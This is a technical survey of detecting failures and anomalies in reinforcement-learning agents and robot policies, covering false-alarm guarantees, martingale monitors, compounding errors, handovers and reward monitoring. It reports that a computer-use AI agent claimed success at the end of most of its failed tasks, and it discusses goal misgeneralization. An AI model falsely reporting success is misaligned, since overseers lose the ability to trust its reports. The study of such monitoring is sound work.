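A fixed threshold must be above the highest scores of normal operation, which may all come from one phase of the task, such as touchdown. Römer and colleagues also tested a threshold that changes during the episode. They use half of the calibration episodes to compute the average score at each step and the other half to measure how far each whole episode strays from that average. This again gives one number per episode, so the guarantee still holds. A third method sets the threshold separately at each step, for example at the 95th percentile of that step's scores. It has no such guarantee, because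 an episode has many chances to exceed the threshold.

Their detector, FIPER, has one score for unfamiliar observations and another for uncertainty about the next actions. It monitors robots that learned from human demonstrations in three simulated and two real tasks. The table gives the share of successful runs in which it raised a false alarm, averaged over target rates from 1% to 10%.

| Threshold | Alarm needs both scores | Alarm needs either score |
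|---|---|---|
| Band around the average episode | 16% | 82% |
| Constant, from episode maxima | 13% | 57% |
| Separate percentile at each step | 35% | 95% |

The methods that calibrate on whole episodes did far better, but 13% and 16% are still well above the average target of 5.5%. One likely reason is that the tests included changed conditions, such as blocks of a new size, while the guarantee covers only successful runs under the original conditions. Römer and colleagues also trained and calibrated the observation score on the same runs. They acknowledge that the theorem strictly requires separate runs, but report that sharing them worked well in practice. The two real tasks had only 10 calibration runs each, too few for any target below 9%. The "either" column is high partly because the guarantee for two separate thresholds is the sum of their error rates, which can be twice the target.

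### Limits of the guarantee

The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the sets of calibration episodes an engineer might have collected. With 19 episodes, the threshold is the highest score among them, which can be low by chance. The actual false-alarm rate exceeds 10% with probability 0.9^19, or about 14%. With 99 episodes and the same 5% target, that probability falls to about 2.5%.

*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati et al., 2026) uses a stricter method that limits the risk of an unlucky set of clean episodes. It tests thresholds from the highest down and keeps the last one whose false-alarm rate passes a statistical test. The true rate is then no higher than the target with 95% probability. A 5% target requires at least 59 clean episodes, because 0.95^59 is the first power of 0.95 below 5%.

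CURA monitors an AI agent that operates a desktop computer. The agent completed 290 of 361 tasks, and in 64 of the 71 failures it ended by reporting success. CURA combines signals such as repeated changes of plan and unexpected screens in a cumulative sum (CUSUM). Kumar and colleagues calibrated its alarm threshold on successful runs only. At a target false alarm rate of 10%, CURA raised false alarms in 6.6% of successful runs and caught 42.3% of the failures, typically 31 steps before the end. An alarm based only on the agent's token count caught 34% at the same target.

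Kumar and colleagues stress that their guarantee limits false alarms but does not cover catching failures. A detector that never raises an alarm would also satisfy it. Römer and colleagues explain that guaranteeing detection would require examples of failures, which they chose not to use because failures can be dangerous to produce and take too many forms to list.

The guarantee also no longer holds if the new episodes come from a different distribution than the calibration episodes. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* lists hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in operator behavior as causes. A new task has the same effect. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) calibrates on some robot tasks and tests on others, but supports this only with the observation that the scores of successful runs look similar on both. A retrained policy also breaks the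 guarantee, because it visits different states.

At a false-alarm rate of 5% per episode, one should expect five false alarms in 100 clean episodes. A fleet of delivery robots, which runs many more episodes than a laboratory arm, would therefore need a much lower rate and proportionally more calibration episodes.

### The guarantee behind COTD

Prashant and colleagues claim a guarantee that their detector, COTD, will detect at least a fraction 1 − δ of out-of-distribution transitions. The other researchers say they can't give such a guarantee. COTD measures how badly five networks reconstruct each transition.

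The detector is calibrated by running the trained policy in the training environment for M steps, which gives five reconstruction errors per step. These 5M errors are sorted from lowest to highest, and the threshold is the error at position δ × 5M. A new transition raises an alarm if all five of its errors are at or above the threshold.

With δ = 5%, the threshold is the 5th percentile of the normal errors, so 95% of normal errors lie above it. Each of a normal transition's five errors has a 5% chance of falling below it, so all five lie above it at least 75% of the time, however the errors depend on each other. The detector would therefore raise an alarm on 75% to 95% of normal transitions. Setting δ to 95% lowers the false-alarm rate per step to 5% or less, but then the guaranteed detection rate is only 5%.

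The calibration data contain no anomalies, so they can only be used to determine how often normal transitions raise alarms. Getting a detection rate from this requires assuming that an anomalous transition has errors at least as large as a normal one. Even then, the guaranteed detection rate is only 1 − 5δ, because a low error from any of the five networks prevents an alarm. Prashant and colleagues say that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false-alarm rate, and they use five networks to reduce false alarms. But requiring all five errors to be large also reduces detections.

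The assumption about errors can also fail. In the LunarLander tests, the agent trained with a wind setting of 0.3, and the altered environments had settings from 0 to 40. With no wind, the lander's motion is more predictable than in training, so the reconstruction errors may well be smaller.

Dependence between steps is a lesser problem. In the published procedure, each calibration transition starts where the last one ended, so the transitions aren't exchangeable, and Prashant and colleagues don't discuss this. By Barber and Pananjady's result, a long calibration run could still give nearly the right false-alarm rate for a single transition. It would not give a rate for a whole episode, which matters because the experiments ended each episode at the first alarm.

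Prashant and colleagues tested each task on 1,000 unchanged episodes, 500 with altered physics and 500 with random changes to the actions. They report only AUROCs, which don't depend on δ, so the experiments don't test the guarantee. COTD's average AUROC over both kinds of altered episode was 0.76. If the scores were Gaussian with equal spread, catching 95% of anomalies would mean a false-alarm rate of about 73%.

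COTD was the best detector on average, as its results for altered physics suggested. With changed actions, DEXTER beat it on three of the four tasks:

| Task | PEDM | DEXTER | COTD |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 0.663 | 0.733 | 0.809 |
| Ant | 0.744 | 0.829 | 0.768 |
| Pendulum | 0.712 | 0.814 | 0.770 |
| CartPole | 0.733 | 0.779 | 0.757 |

The experiments are decent evidence that reconstruction errors rank transitions usefully. An engineer who wants a guarantee could keep COTD's score and calibrate it on the highest score in each episode. This would limit false alarms, but the engineer would still need to measure the detection rate.

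### Monitoring without episodes

Some systems run for weeks without a natural end, so there are no episodes to collect. For these, statisticians have developed the conformal test martingale, which keeps a running total of the evidence that the data have stopped being exchangeable. At each step it computes a p-value, the share of earlier scores that are at least as high as the new one. If the scores are exchangeable, p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The total starts at 1, and each step multiplies it by

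ε p^(ε − 1)

for some ε between 0 and 1. The average of this factor is exactly 1 when p is uniform, so the total has no tendency to grow under normal conditions. With ε = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the total by 5, and a p-value of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.71.

By Ville's inequality, the probability that such a total ever reaches a level λ is at most 1/λ. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) explains that with an alarm threshold of λ = 100, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 1%, however long the system runs.

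Correlated scores quickly break this guarantee. Suppose scores are normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.95 between consecutive scores. If one score reaches the top 1%, then p = 0.01 and the total rises from 1 to 5. The next score is likely to be high too, with a typical p-value of about 0.014, which raises the total to 21. This triggers an alarm at λ = 20, the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate, even though the second score nearly repeats the first.

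Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, ran the best-controlled test of this in a closed loop. They used a martingale to monitor a filter that corrected a pretrained model's forecasts while it ran. Each alarm made the filter adapt faster, which changed the errors that the martingale scored next. The system is not a reinforcement-learning agent, but as with such an agent, its responses affect its later inputs.

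One test used a configuration fixed in advance on five real data streams, including weather and electricity use, with three forecasting models, three random seeds and three versions of the system. At a 5% false-alarm rate, about 7 of the 135 runs on uncorrupted data should have raised an alarm, but all 135 did, between 18 and 1,340 times each.

The real streams may have contained genuine changes, so some of these alarms could have been correct. Two control experiments make that an insufficient explanation:

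- On independent synthetic scores, the same software raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs, so the code was not at fault.
- On synthetic data with no change in them at all, but with the full loop running, it raised alarms in 60 of 60 runs, each time within the first 67 steps.

Han and Qu don't identify which part of the loop was responsible. Other detectors from the same family did no better. Two of them, one based on CUSUM, raised alarms in all 135 runs even at a threshold of 100,000.

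On the weather stream, alarms came every 5 to 10 steps during a period of high error, and the filter's responses to them made the next large error about 12 times bigger than it was without the monitor. With two of the three forecasting models, the filter's error grew out of control in all six runs. Han and Qu traced this to one part of the response, a reset of the filter's uncertainty estimates. The error did not grow out of control when the filter received the true values 96 steps late.

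Newer theory still requires exchangeable normal data, but it offers a choice of guarantee. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) uses one family of statistics to control either the chance of ever raising a false alarm or the average time between false alarms. The second guarantee suits a system that runs indefinitely, where false alarms are tolerable if they are rare enough. The paper also proves that such methods are limited in detecting a change that comes at a fixed early step, because as monitoring continues, the data from after the change eventually outnumber the data from before it and the monitor adapts to the anomaly.

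## The policy chooses its own inputs

Han and Qu's filter influenced its own later inputs by responding to alarms. A reinforcement-learning agent influences its inputs at every step, even without an alarm, because its action helps determine the next state. This breaks the assumption that inputs do not depend on the system's outputs. Normal data recorded from an agent reflect how one policy acts as well as how the environment normally behaves.

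### The visitation distribution

The visitation distribution is how often a given policy, in a given environment, reaches each state. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, define it for tasks with a fixed number of steps T. Let d_π^t(s) be the probability that the agent is in state s at step t if it has followed policy π from the start. The visitation distribution is the average over the steps:

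d_π(s) = (1/T) Σ_t d_π^t(s)

Each step's distribution follows from the one before:

d_π^{t+1}(s′) = Σ_s Σ_a d_π^t(s) π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a)

The probability of a trajectory is a product that includes both the policy π and the dynamics P, so a change in either can shift the distribution of states the agent visits. A detector that scores only states can't be used to determine which of the two has changed.

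Much of the theory uses a discounted version. *Note on Performance Difference Lemma* (Sun, 2021) weights step h by (1 − γ)γ^h, where γ is a number below 1. With γ = 0.99, the first 100 steps get 63% of the weight, however long the agent runs. An alarm can go off at any step, so the undiscounted version is better for fitting a detector.

When episodes differ in length, longer ones contribute more steps to the pooled data. Suppose a lander touches down after 200 steps in nine episodes out of ten, and in the tenth it hovers until the time limit at step 1,000. The hovering episode then supplies 1,000 of the 2,800 steps, or 36%. A detector fitted to the pooled steps would treat hovering as normal, although it is a rare failure.

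Two policies that do the same task equally well can have very different visitation distributions. In *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) plotted the states visited by six agents controlling a simulated humanoid robot, two from each of three training algorithms. They found almost no overlap, even between agents trained with the same algorithm. Their plotting method, t-SNE, tends to exaggerate the gaps between groups, but videos showed that each agent kept its balance by holding the robot's upper body in its own fixed posture, which explains the separation. A detector fitted to one agent would probably flag another agent's successful run.

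### Replay buffer or final policy

Many agents train from a replay buffer, a store of past transitions that the learning algorithm samples at random. The buffer is readily available as normal data for a detector, but it mixes transitions from many past policies, including poor ones. The LunarLander agent in Mittag and colleagues' benchmark trained for 210,000 steps with a buffer of 100,000, so its final buffer covered almost half of training. They instead fitted their detectors to 30 new episodes of the final policy.

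The choice of training data can decide whether a fault raises an alarm. Suppose half the buffer comes from early policies, under which the lander's tilt has a standard deviation of 0.5, and half from later ones, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The mean tilt is zero in both halves, so the buffer's variance is (0.25 + 0.01)/2 = 0.13. A weak side engine now lets the lander tilt to 0.4. The squared Mahalanobis distance is 0.16/0.01 = 16 for a detector fitted to the final policy's data and 0.16/0.13 = 1.2 for one fitted to the buffer. With a threshold of 3.8, which gives 5% false alarms per step on Gaussian data, only the first detector raises an alarm.

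The buffer is still the better source for judging whether the agent has trained on similar states. If the agent has practised hundreds of recoveries from a tilt of 0.4, it needs no help, whatever caused the tilt. The uncertainty of a Q-network, which Sedlmeier and colleagues used as a score, comes closer to measuring this kind of familiarity. To judge whether the environment has changed, the better source is the set of states the final policy visits.

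An engineer can also reweight old data. The weight of a state-action pair is the probability that the current policy reaches it, divided by its share of the data. States that make up 4% of the buffer but 1% of the final policy's visits would get a weight of 0.25. *DualDICE* (2019) estimates these ratios from data produced by several unknown policies. Reweighting can't supply states that the old policies never reached.

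Müller and colleagues describe the same choice as one of when to train the detector. Training it alongside the agent requires no extra episodes, but the policy keeps changing while the detector is being trained. Training it afterwards means the policy is fixed, but it requires extra episodes, and nobody knows in advance how many are enough.

### Errors that produce novel inputs

A classifier that errs on 1% of images makes one error on average in 100 independent images.

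Now suppose an agent has a 1% chance per step of a slip from which it can't recover, and an episode lasts 100 steps. The chance that it is still on the familiar path after t steps is 0.99^t. The expected number of steps off the path, counting the step of the slip, is

Σ_{t=1}^{100} (1 − 0.99^t) = 37.2

The off-path steps are also very unevenly distributed. About 37% of episodes have no slip, and the other 63% spend an average of 59 steps off the path. If the agent always returned to the path after three steps, the expected number of off-path steps per episode would be only about 3. The error rate alone is therefore a poor predictor of how many novel inputs a detector will face.

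The slip happens in a familiar state, so a per-input detector can flag only the inputs that follow it. The sensors still work and the transition probabilities have not changed, so there is no sensory or dynamic anomaly by Nasvytis and colleagues' definitions. An alarm would correctly signal that the agent needs help, but a benchmark that labels steps by changes to the environment would count it as a false alarm.

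Müller and colleagues give an example in which an external change combines with the agent's own errors. Someone has moved a shelf, and the agent drives over it. Products fall off, block the way and damage the agent. The agent caused all of this novelty except the moved shelf, and a detector that reacts only to the products on the floor is too late to prevent the collision.

This also affects how researchers can test detectors. They can show the same novel photographs to every classifier, but an agent's novel states exist only once a policy reaches them. Mittag and colleagues therefore applied four of their nine faults, such as a stuck engine command, while the agent was flying. They added the other five, including delayed readings, to recorded flights. Using recordings makes the comparison cleaner but leaves out part of a real sensor fault's effect, because a pilot receiving delayed readings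 would have fired the engines at different times.

### How quickly errors compound

Theory on this problem comes mostly from imitation learning, in which an agent learns to copy an expert from recorded demonstrations. The simplest method, behavior cloning, treats each recorded state as an input and the expert's action as its label. The gap between training inputs and later inputs is easier to study here than in reinforcement learning, because the imitator has seen only the expert's states. A reinforcement-learning agent trains on states it reaches itself, so it gets some practice at recovering from its mistakes.

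Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the imitator's extra cost can grow with the square of the episode's length. Let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let ε be the imitator's average error rate on the expert's states. One way to derive the bound is this:

1. Run the expert and the imitator from the same start, with the same random events. They stay in identical states until they first choose different actions.
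2. Let ε_t be the chance that the imitator would choose a different action in the state the expert reaches at step t. The chance that they first disagree at step t is at most ε_t.
3. A first disagreement at step t can spoil only the remaining T − t + 1 steps, and each costs at most 1.
4. Adding up the steps gives J(π) − J(π*) ≤ Σ_t ε_t (T − t + 1) ≤ T Σ_t ε_t = T²ε, where J is the expected total cost and π* is the expert.

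For 100 steps and a 1% error rate, the bound is 100, which is the highest cost possible, so it is useless. At a 0.1% error rate the bound is 10, while the true cost is 4.9 if the agent cannot recover from a slip. Most of the gap comes from the last inequality in step 4. When errors are spread evenly over the steps, the sum before that inequality is only 5.05, about half of T²ε. The cost reaches T²ε when all the errors fall on the first step, and Ross and colleagues cite an example that does so.

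Ross and colleagues also give a much better bound, uTε, for mistakes that the expert could repair. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over right afterwards. With u = 3, a 1% error rate adds at most 3 over 100 steps. But ε is now the error rate on the states the imitator reaches, which behavior cloning doesn't control. Their method, DAgger, runs the current imitator, labels each state reached with the action the expert would have taken, adds these examples to the training data and trains again. Over several rounds, the data come to cover the states that the imitator visits.

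Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the quadratic growth is often avoidable without any of this. They studied the logarithmic loss, which penalises the imitator by −log of the probability it gave to the expert's action. For a deterministic expert, n demonstrations, a finite set Π of candidate policies that includes the expert, and total rewards between 0 and R, the loss in expected reward is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

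8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

The bound does not depend on the length of the episode. With 1,000 candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations, a reward of 1 for success and δ = 5%, the imitator's success rate is at most 8.5 percentage points below the expert's, whether an episode has 100 steps or 10,000. The older analysis multiplies the error by the number of steps, which for 100 steps gives a bound of about 1 before constants.

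The proof counts disagreements by episode. The expert's run and the imitator's run are the same until they first disagree, so the chance that they disagree at some point is the same on either one's states. The bound on this chance depends on the number of demonstrations, not their length. A 1% chance of a first slip at each of 100 steps gives a 63% chance of a slip per episode, which the theorem rules out once there are enough demonstrations. Each mistake can still do as much harm as before, but mistakes must be rarer per step when the demonstrations are longer.

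The result depends on the policy using the same parameters at every time step. If the policy has separate parameters for each step, the number of candidate policies grows with episode length, and the quadratic growth returns when every step carries a reward. It also returns, in the worst case, for experts who act at random. Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a walking robot and on the Atari game BeamRider, and the imitator's loss did not grow with episode length. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found a strong dependence on length in tasks where the imitator had less information than the expert, and a weaker dependence for DAgger. It suggests that the main cause is a class of policies that can't represent the expert, a case that Foster and colleagues' theorem rules out by assumption.

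With continuous actions, errors can grow much faster than the square of the number of steps. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that a smooth, deterministic imitator's error when it acts can be exponentially larger, in the number of steps, than its error on the expert's data. This holds for any algorithm that learns only from demonstrations, even if disturbances to the system die out without control.

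The earlier bounds don't contradict this because they count how often the imitator picks exactly the expert's action. A steering angle that is off by a thousandth of a degree counts as a mistake, so with continuous actions the error rate is typically 100% and the T²ε bound is useless. Small deviations can also grow. A deviation of 0.001 that increases by 20% per step reaches 9.1 after 50 steps.

The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert. Each expert's actions would destabilise the other system, and the demonstrations don't reveal which system the imitator is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but wouldn't copy the expert. In a simulation of such a system, doing nothing and acting at random produced larger errors than the learned policies at first, but did better than all of them over time.

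Simchowitz and colleagues point to three ways around the result: policies that choose several actions in advance (action chunking), policies with more complex randomness, and demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of states. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) shows that predicting the expert's actions from past states reduces the error growth as much as chunking does.

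Measurements suggest that growing errors are a practical problem too. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) tracked how action errors spread from individual states of imitation-learned policies. Few states could confidently be called stable, and errors commonly grew wherever the growth rate could be determined. The growth levelled off over longer periods, so an exponential curve describes only the early part.

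### Handover after an alarm

An alarm is usually meant to trigger a change of controller. Müller and colleagues suggest switching to a more cautious policy or handing over to a human. Either response replaces π in the visitation distribution, so the detector's normal data no longer represent the inputs that follow.

Suppose the lander from the altimeter example, with the same figures for normal flight, has a backup that takes over after a false alarm, hovers at height 1.0 and waits. The agent almost never hovers that high, so the squared Mahalanobis distance is 12.8, more than double the 5% threshold of 6.0. The alarm therefore stays on while the backup hovers. If control returns to the agent only when the alarm stops, the agent never gets it back.

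Returning control also has risks, which Lan and colleagues measured. They ran one agent for 200 episodes and drew five states from each of the best 100. A second, independently trained agent took over in those states and had to keep the robot from falling. Both agents in each row of the table used the same training algorithm, either PPO or SAC.

| Robot | Algorithm | Failures if the first agent continues | Failures if the second takes over |
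|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | PPO | 3.9% | 81.6% |
| Humanoid | SAC | 0.9% | 38.0% |
| Walker2d | PPO | 0.0% | 70.1% |
| Hopper | SAC | 0.4% | 32.6% |
| Ant | PPO | 1.0% | 3.5% |

The four-legged Ant rarely falls, so it tolerates a change of controller. The humanoid needs its posture corrected first, and most agents had never practised that. A false alarm that changes the controller can therefore make such a robot fall.

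Lan and colleagues also tested whether the agent's own value estimate, Q, predicts failure. When SAC agents took over a humanoid from other SAC agents, Q averaged 103 in states where they went on to fail and 305 where they succeeded. If the published spreads (136 and 182) describe single states and are roughly Gaussian, Q predicts failure with an AUROC of about 0.81. The same calculation gives 0.63 on Hopper. Q averaged 590 in the agents' own states, so a threshold that separates familiar from unfamiliar states would also flag most of the successful handovers.

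One remedy is to train agents for takeovers. Lan and colleagues restarted SAC agents during training from states that earlier versions of their policies had visited. This cut the failure rate after a takeover by more than a factor of three in most settings.

A false-alarm guarantee calibrated on whole episodes holds up to the first alarm, because until then a monitored run is identical to an unmonitored one. A threshold set from the highest score in each clean, unmonitored episode therefore limits the chance that an episode has any false alarm. The guarantee does not cover alarms after a handover. To calibrate for those, an engineer would need episodes that include handovers, recorded with the backup and the switching rule in place.

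### Feedback that hides a fault

Feedback can also have the opposite effect and keep the agent's states normal when something is broken. Let s be a robot's distance from its target position, with the dynamics

s′ = s + a + b + w

where a is the action, b is a constant push that is normally 0, and w is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The controller has a memory z, which adds up past deviations:

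a = −0.5s − z,  z′ = z + 0.1s

In normal operation s, a and z all average 0. The standard deviation is 0.127 for s and 0.067 for a.

Now a motor fault adds a push of b = 0.5. The robot drifts off target, the deviations build up in z, and z rises until it cancels the push. To see that the cancellation is complete, let y = z − 0.5. The equations become

s′ = 0.5s − y + w,  y′ = y + 0.1s

which are exactly those of the healthy robot, with y in place of z. The only difference is that y starts near −0.5 instead of near 0, and the effect of the start dies out by about 23% per step. In the table, a detector for s and another for a each have a false-alarm rate of 5% per step.

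| Steps after the push begins | Mean of s | Alarms on s | Mean of a | Alarms on a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5% | 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 98% | −0.25 | 96% |
| 3 | 0.83 | over 99% | −0.54 | over 99% |
| 8 | 0.30 | 66% | −0.60 | over 99% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 15% | −0.56 | over 99% |
| 20 | −0.01 | 5% | −0.50 | over 99% |

After 20 steps, the state detector is back at its false-alarm rate. Looking at several states together wouldn't help, because the whole sequence of states now has its normal distribution. A detector that uses only states can therefore catch this fault only during the transient. The mean action, however, has permanently shifted by 7.4 standard deviations. A transition detector that uses the action also finds the fault at any time, since s′ − s − a now averages 0.5 with a noise of 0.1.

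Even the transient can be too small to detect. If the push builds up evenly over 1,000 steps, the mean of s shifts by only 0.005 during the buildup, which is 4% of a standard deviation.

The hidden fault still matters because countering it uses up some of the motor's capacity. If the motor can't deliver an action stronger than 1, countering a push of 0.5 takes half of that capacity. A push of 1.2 would move the robot at least 0.2 farther off target at every step, without limit.

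The example depends on the controller's memory. A controller with a = −0.5s and no memory would settle at a mean of s = 1.0, which is 8.7 standard deviations from normal. If a deterministic policy depends only on the current state, each state fixes the action, so a constant push always shows in how one state leads to the next. The push can be completely hidden only if the policy is recurrent or a lower-level controller has memory. Lower-level controllers with memory are common in robots, where the learned policy sets a target position and a separate control loop drives the motors towards it. The policy's action may then look normal too, and a detector would need the motor commands to detect the push.

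Control engineers have long known about this effect. *Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software* (2013) notes, in a study of a helicopter model, that feedback generally weakens a fault's effect and so makes the fault harder to detect.

van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning signals for loss of control*, demonstrated it on real drones. They cut off part of a propeller blade and flew the drone in 247 flights with 0%, 10% or 15% damage, both hovering and following a path, with and without wind. With 10% damage the drone's flight path stayed close to that of an undamaged drone. With 15% it sometimes lost control in demanding conditions, and at around 30% it consistently did.

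The warning was in the rotor speeds, which reflect the controller's commands to the motors. A system close to instability takes longer to settle after a disturbance, so successive readings become more alike. van Beers and colleagues measured the correlation between neighbouring rotor-speed readings in a sliding window. This correlation was higher in damaged drones than in undamaged ones, with an AUROC of 0.59 at 10% damage and 0.76 at 15%. An AUROC of 0.59 is a weak signal for a single window. The method detected a decline that didn't show in the flight path, but it needs a healthy reference flight and doesn't measure how close the drone is to losing control.

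### The stationary distribution objection

A per-input detector could still work as long as the policy and the environment stay fixed. The agent's states then follow a fixed long-run distribution, and an engineer can fit a detector to that distribution as if the states were images.

*Steady State Analysis of Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, 2020) proves that in tasks made up of episodes, each policy has exactly one stationary distribution, provided the average episode length is finite under every policy. A stationary distribution is a distribution over states that a further step leaves unchanged. Many researchers had thought that it didn't exist or didn't matter in episodic tasks. Huang joins the episodes into one endless run, in which the end of each leads to the start of the next.

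In the long run, the share of normal steps on which a per-input detector raises a false alarm, by scoring above τ, therefore approaches the probability of such a score under the stationary distribution, however strongly neighbouring steps depend on each other. With enough normal episodes, the engineer can choose τ to give the intended false-alarm rate per step. The agent's influence on its inputs does no harm here, because it is the same in the calibration data and in later use.

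The changed environment has its own stationary distribution, so in the long run a per-input detector catches a fault only to the extent that this distribution differs from the original one. The two differ greatly for a CartPole agent that can no longer balance its pole, but they are identical for the robot with the reversed motor on the circular track. The distribution of positions is also unchanged for the robot whose controller has cancelled a push. Adding the action to the detector's input would expose the push, but not the reversed motor if the policy sends the same command at every station.

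Pooling all the steps also discards when each state occurs. A lander at rest on the pad is normal, so one that is on the ground at step 3 gets the same low novelty score as one that lands at step 200. The engineer could add the time step to the input, but would then have far fewer examples of each combination of state and time step.

The argument also holds only if the policy stays fixed. After the policy is retrained, the old detector may flag an improvement as an anomaly. An agent that keeps learning during use has no fixed distribution of inputs for a detector to fit.

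## Errors that show up late

Even with a fixed policy and the right normal data, an agent's mistake can take many steps to reduce its reward. Unlike a photograph, an action has no correct label, because its quality depends on what follows. Let V(s) be the expected total reward if the policy carries on as usual from state s, and Q(s, a), as before, the expected total after action a. A bad action lowers the expected total reward by V(s) − Q(s, a), but the reward at that step may show none of this loss. For example, a driving agent rewarded for distance covered earns more at each step it delays braking, until it hits something.

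A useful detector therefore has to pick out the situations that lead to failure, and do so while someone can still act.

### Novelty and competence

A policy's competence is its expected return, the average total reward it collects in an episode. The policy has lost competence if its expected return has fallen. An environment is novel if the distribution of the agent's observations or transitions has changed. Novelty and loss of competence can each occur without the other.

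| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Dry road, ordinary traffic | Wet road that looks dry |
| Novel | A pink lorry in the next lane | Fog thicker than any in training |

A policy that succeeds 91% of the time still fails 9% of the time when nothing has changed, so a single failed run does not show that it has lost competence. *EqC* (2026), a study of robots that keep learning, lists slipping contacts, hidden objects and accumulated control errors as frequent causes of failure in normal set-ups. It therefore labels runs by whether the robot completed the task, not by whether the scene looked unfamiliar.

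*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* gives figures for all four combinations. A robot had to close a box, which was an unfamiliar size in some runs. The detector scored how unusual the policy's internal encoding of the observation was.

| Box size | Runs that succeeded | Successes flagged | Runs that failed | Failures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 91% | 2% | 9% | 25% |
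| Unfamiliar | 41% | 100% | 59% | 100% |

The detector flagged the unfamiliar box every time, but its alarms did not predict whether the robot would close it. Its accuracy across all runs was still 78%, because most failures happened with unfamiliar boxes. Accuracy would have been much lower in a test with more novelty that did not cause failures.

Römer and colleagues also sorted their runs on five robot tasks by outcome and familiarity. An older novelty detector, which measures the distance from an observation to the nearest cluster of normal ones, raised false alarms in 76% of successful runs. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, was 0.67 for their own novelty score, 0.74 for uncertainty about the robot's next actions, and 0.78 for an alarm that required both. Scoring only the current step flagged most successful runs. Summing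 the score over the last few steps removed many of these false alarms and delayed detection only slightly, so a brief unfamiliar moment was often harmless.

### A capable agent with the wrong goal

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally defines goal misgeneralization as a failure in which the agent is still robustly capable on new inputs, but at a different objective, and its policy is far from optimal for the intended one. This can happen when two goals lead to the same behavior throughout training.

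Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, studied goal misgeneralization in CoinRun, the platform game from the policy-entropy experiments. During training the coin was always at the far right. When they put it in random places, the agent jumped over it and ran on to the right-hand wall. The agent isn't penalized for the jump, so the only sign of the mistake is that it never receives the reward of 10.

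Trinh and colleagues let the agent hand over individual steps to an expert, a second agent trained with the coin in random places. They ran each method on 1,000 levels. With five methods, the agent asked for help when its action probabilities were uncertain. All five did better than giving the agent no help, but it mostly asked at the far wall, after it had passed the coin.

Two other methods used Deep SVDD, a novelty detector that trains a network to map normal inputs close to a single point and scores each input by its distance from that point. Deep SVDD applied to the policy's internal features did better than the uncertainty scores, but only about as well as asking for help at random steps. Random requests come early as well as late, so the expert often takes over before the agent has passed the coin.

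Trinh and colleagues showed that better timing was possible by training a helper directly on the test levels to decide when to ask for help, which an engineer couldn't do in practice. When the helper received the raw image, it asked on 11.4% of steps with the coin present and never without it. When it received only the agent's internal features, it asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without, mostly near ledges. The features seem to contain no information about the coin, because the agent only needed to learn to run right. A novelty detector fitted to them can't register that the coin has moved, while one fitted to raw images has to pick up a change of only a few pixels.

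Random requests for help also did well in a larger comparison, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), which tested 23 methods in 19 simulated environments, including mazes, video games and robot manipulation. Each method's score was its reward minus a penalty for each expert step, averaged over a range of penalties. No method was best in more than 3 environments, and asking at random with a tuned frequency often matched or beat the novelty and confidence scores. Simple confidence scores significantly outperformed the novelty detector Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments. Policies trained on the test environments did much better in 10 environments, so the detectors were missing available information.

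### Watching the rewards

An engineer could instead monitor competence directly, through the rewards. The difficulty is that rewards within an episode are correlated and vary in how noisy they are. Greenberg and Mannor (2020), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, treat the rewards of an episode as one long vector x, and estimate its covariance matrix Σ from recorded normal episodes. If the rewards are Gaussian and every step's average falls by the same amount, the best test raises an alarm when this weighted sum is too low:

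s = 1ᵀ Σ⁻¹ x

Here 1 is a vector of ones. The formula gives noisy steps little weight. Suppose an episode has two uncorrelated rewards with variances of 1 and 100, and both fall by 1. The plain sum falls by 2, or 0.2 standard deviations, while the weighted sum falls by 1.0 standard deviation.

Greenberg and Mannor set the alarm threshold by resampling whole episodes, so that the chance of any false alarm over 30 or 50 episodes would be 5%. In tests on Pendulum, HalfCheetah and a simulated humanoid, the actual rates were close to that, even though rewards in HalfCheetah are correlated over hundreds of steps. When they increased the agent's penalty for using its motors, their tests always detected the change, usually within a few episodes. A test on the plain average reward missed the change in Pendulum even when the penalty was tripled.

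No detector that ignores rewards could have found this change. Changing the penalty on actions doesn't affect how a fixed policy acts, so the distribution of states and actions stays exactly the same.

Rewards are an imperfect measure of competence too. In Pendulum, the reward variance at some steps is up to 100,000 times that at others, so a few low-variance steps dominate the weighted sum in Greenberg and Mannor's test. When they shortened the pole, the test could raise an alarm even though the average reward had risen.

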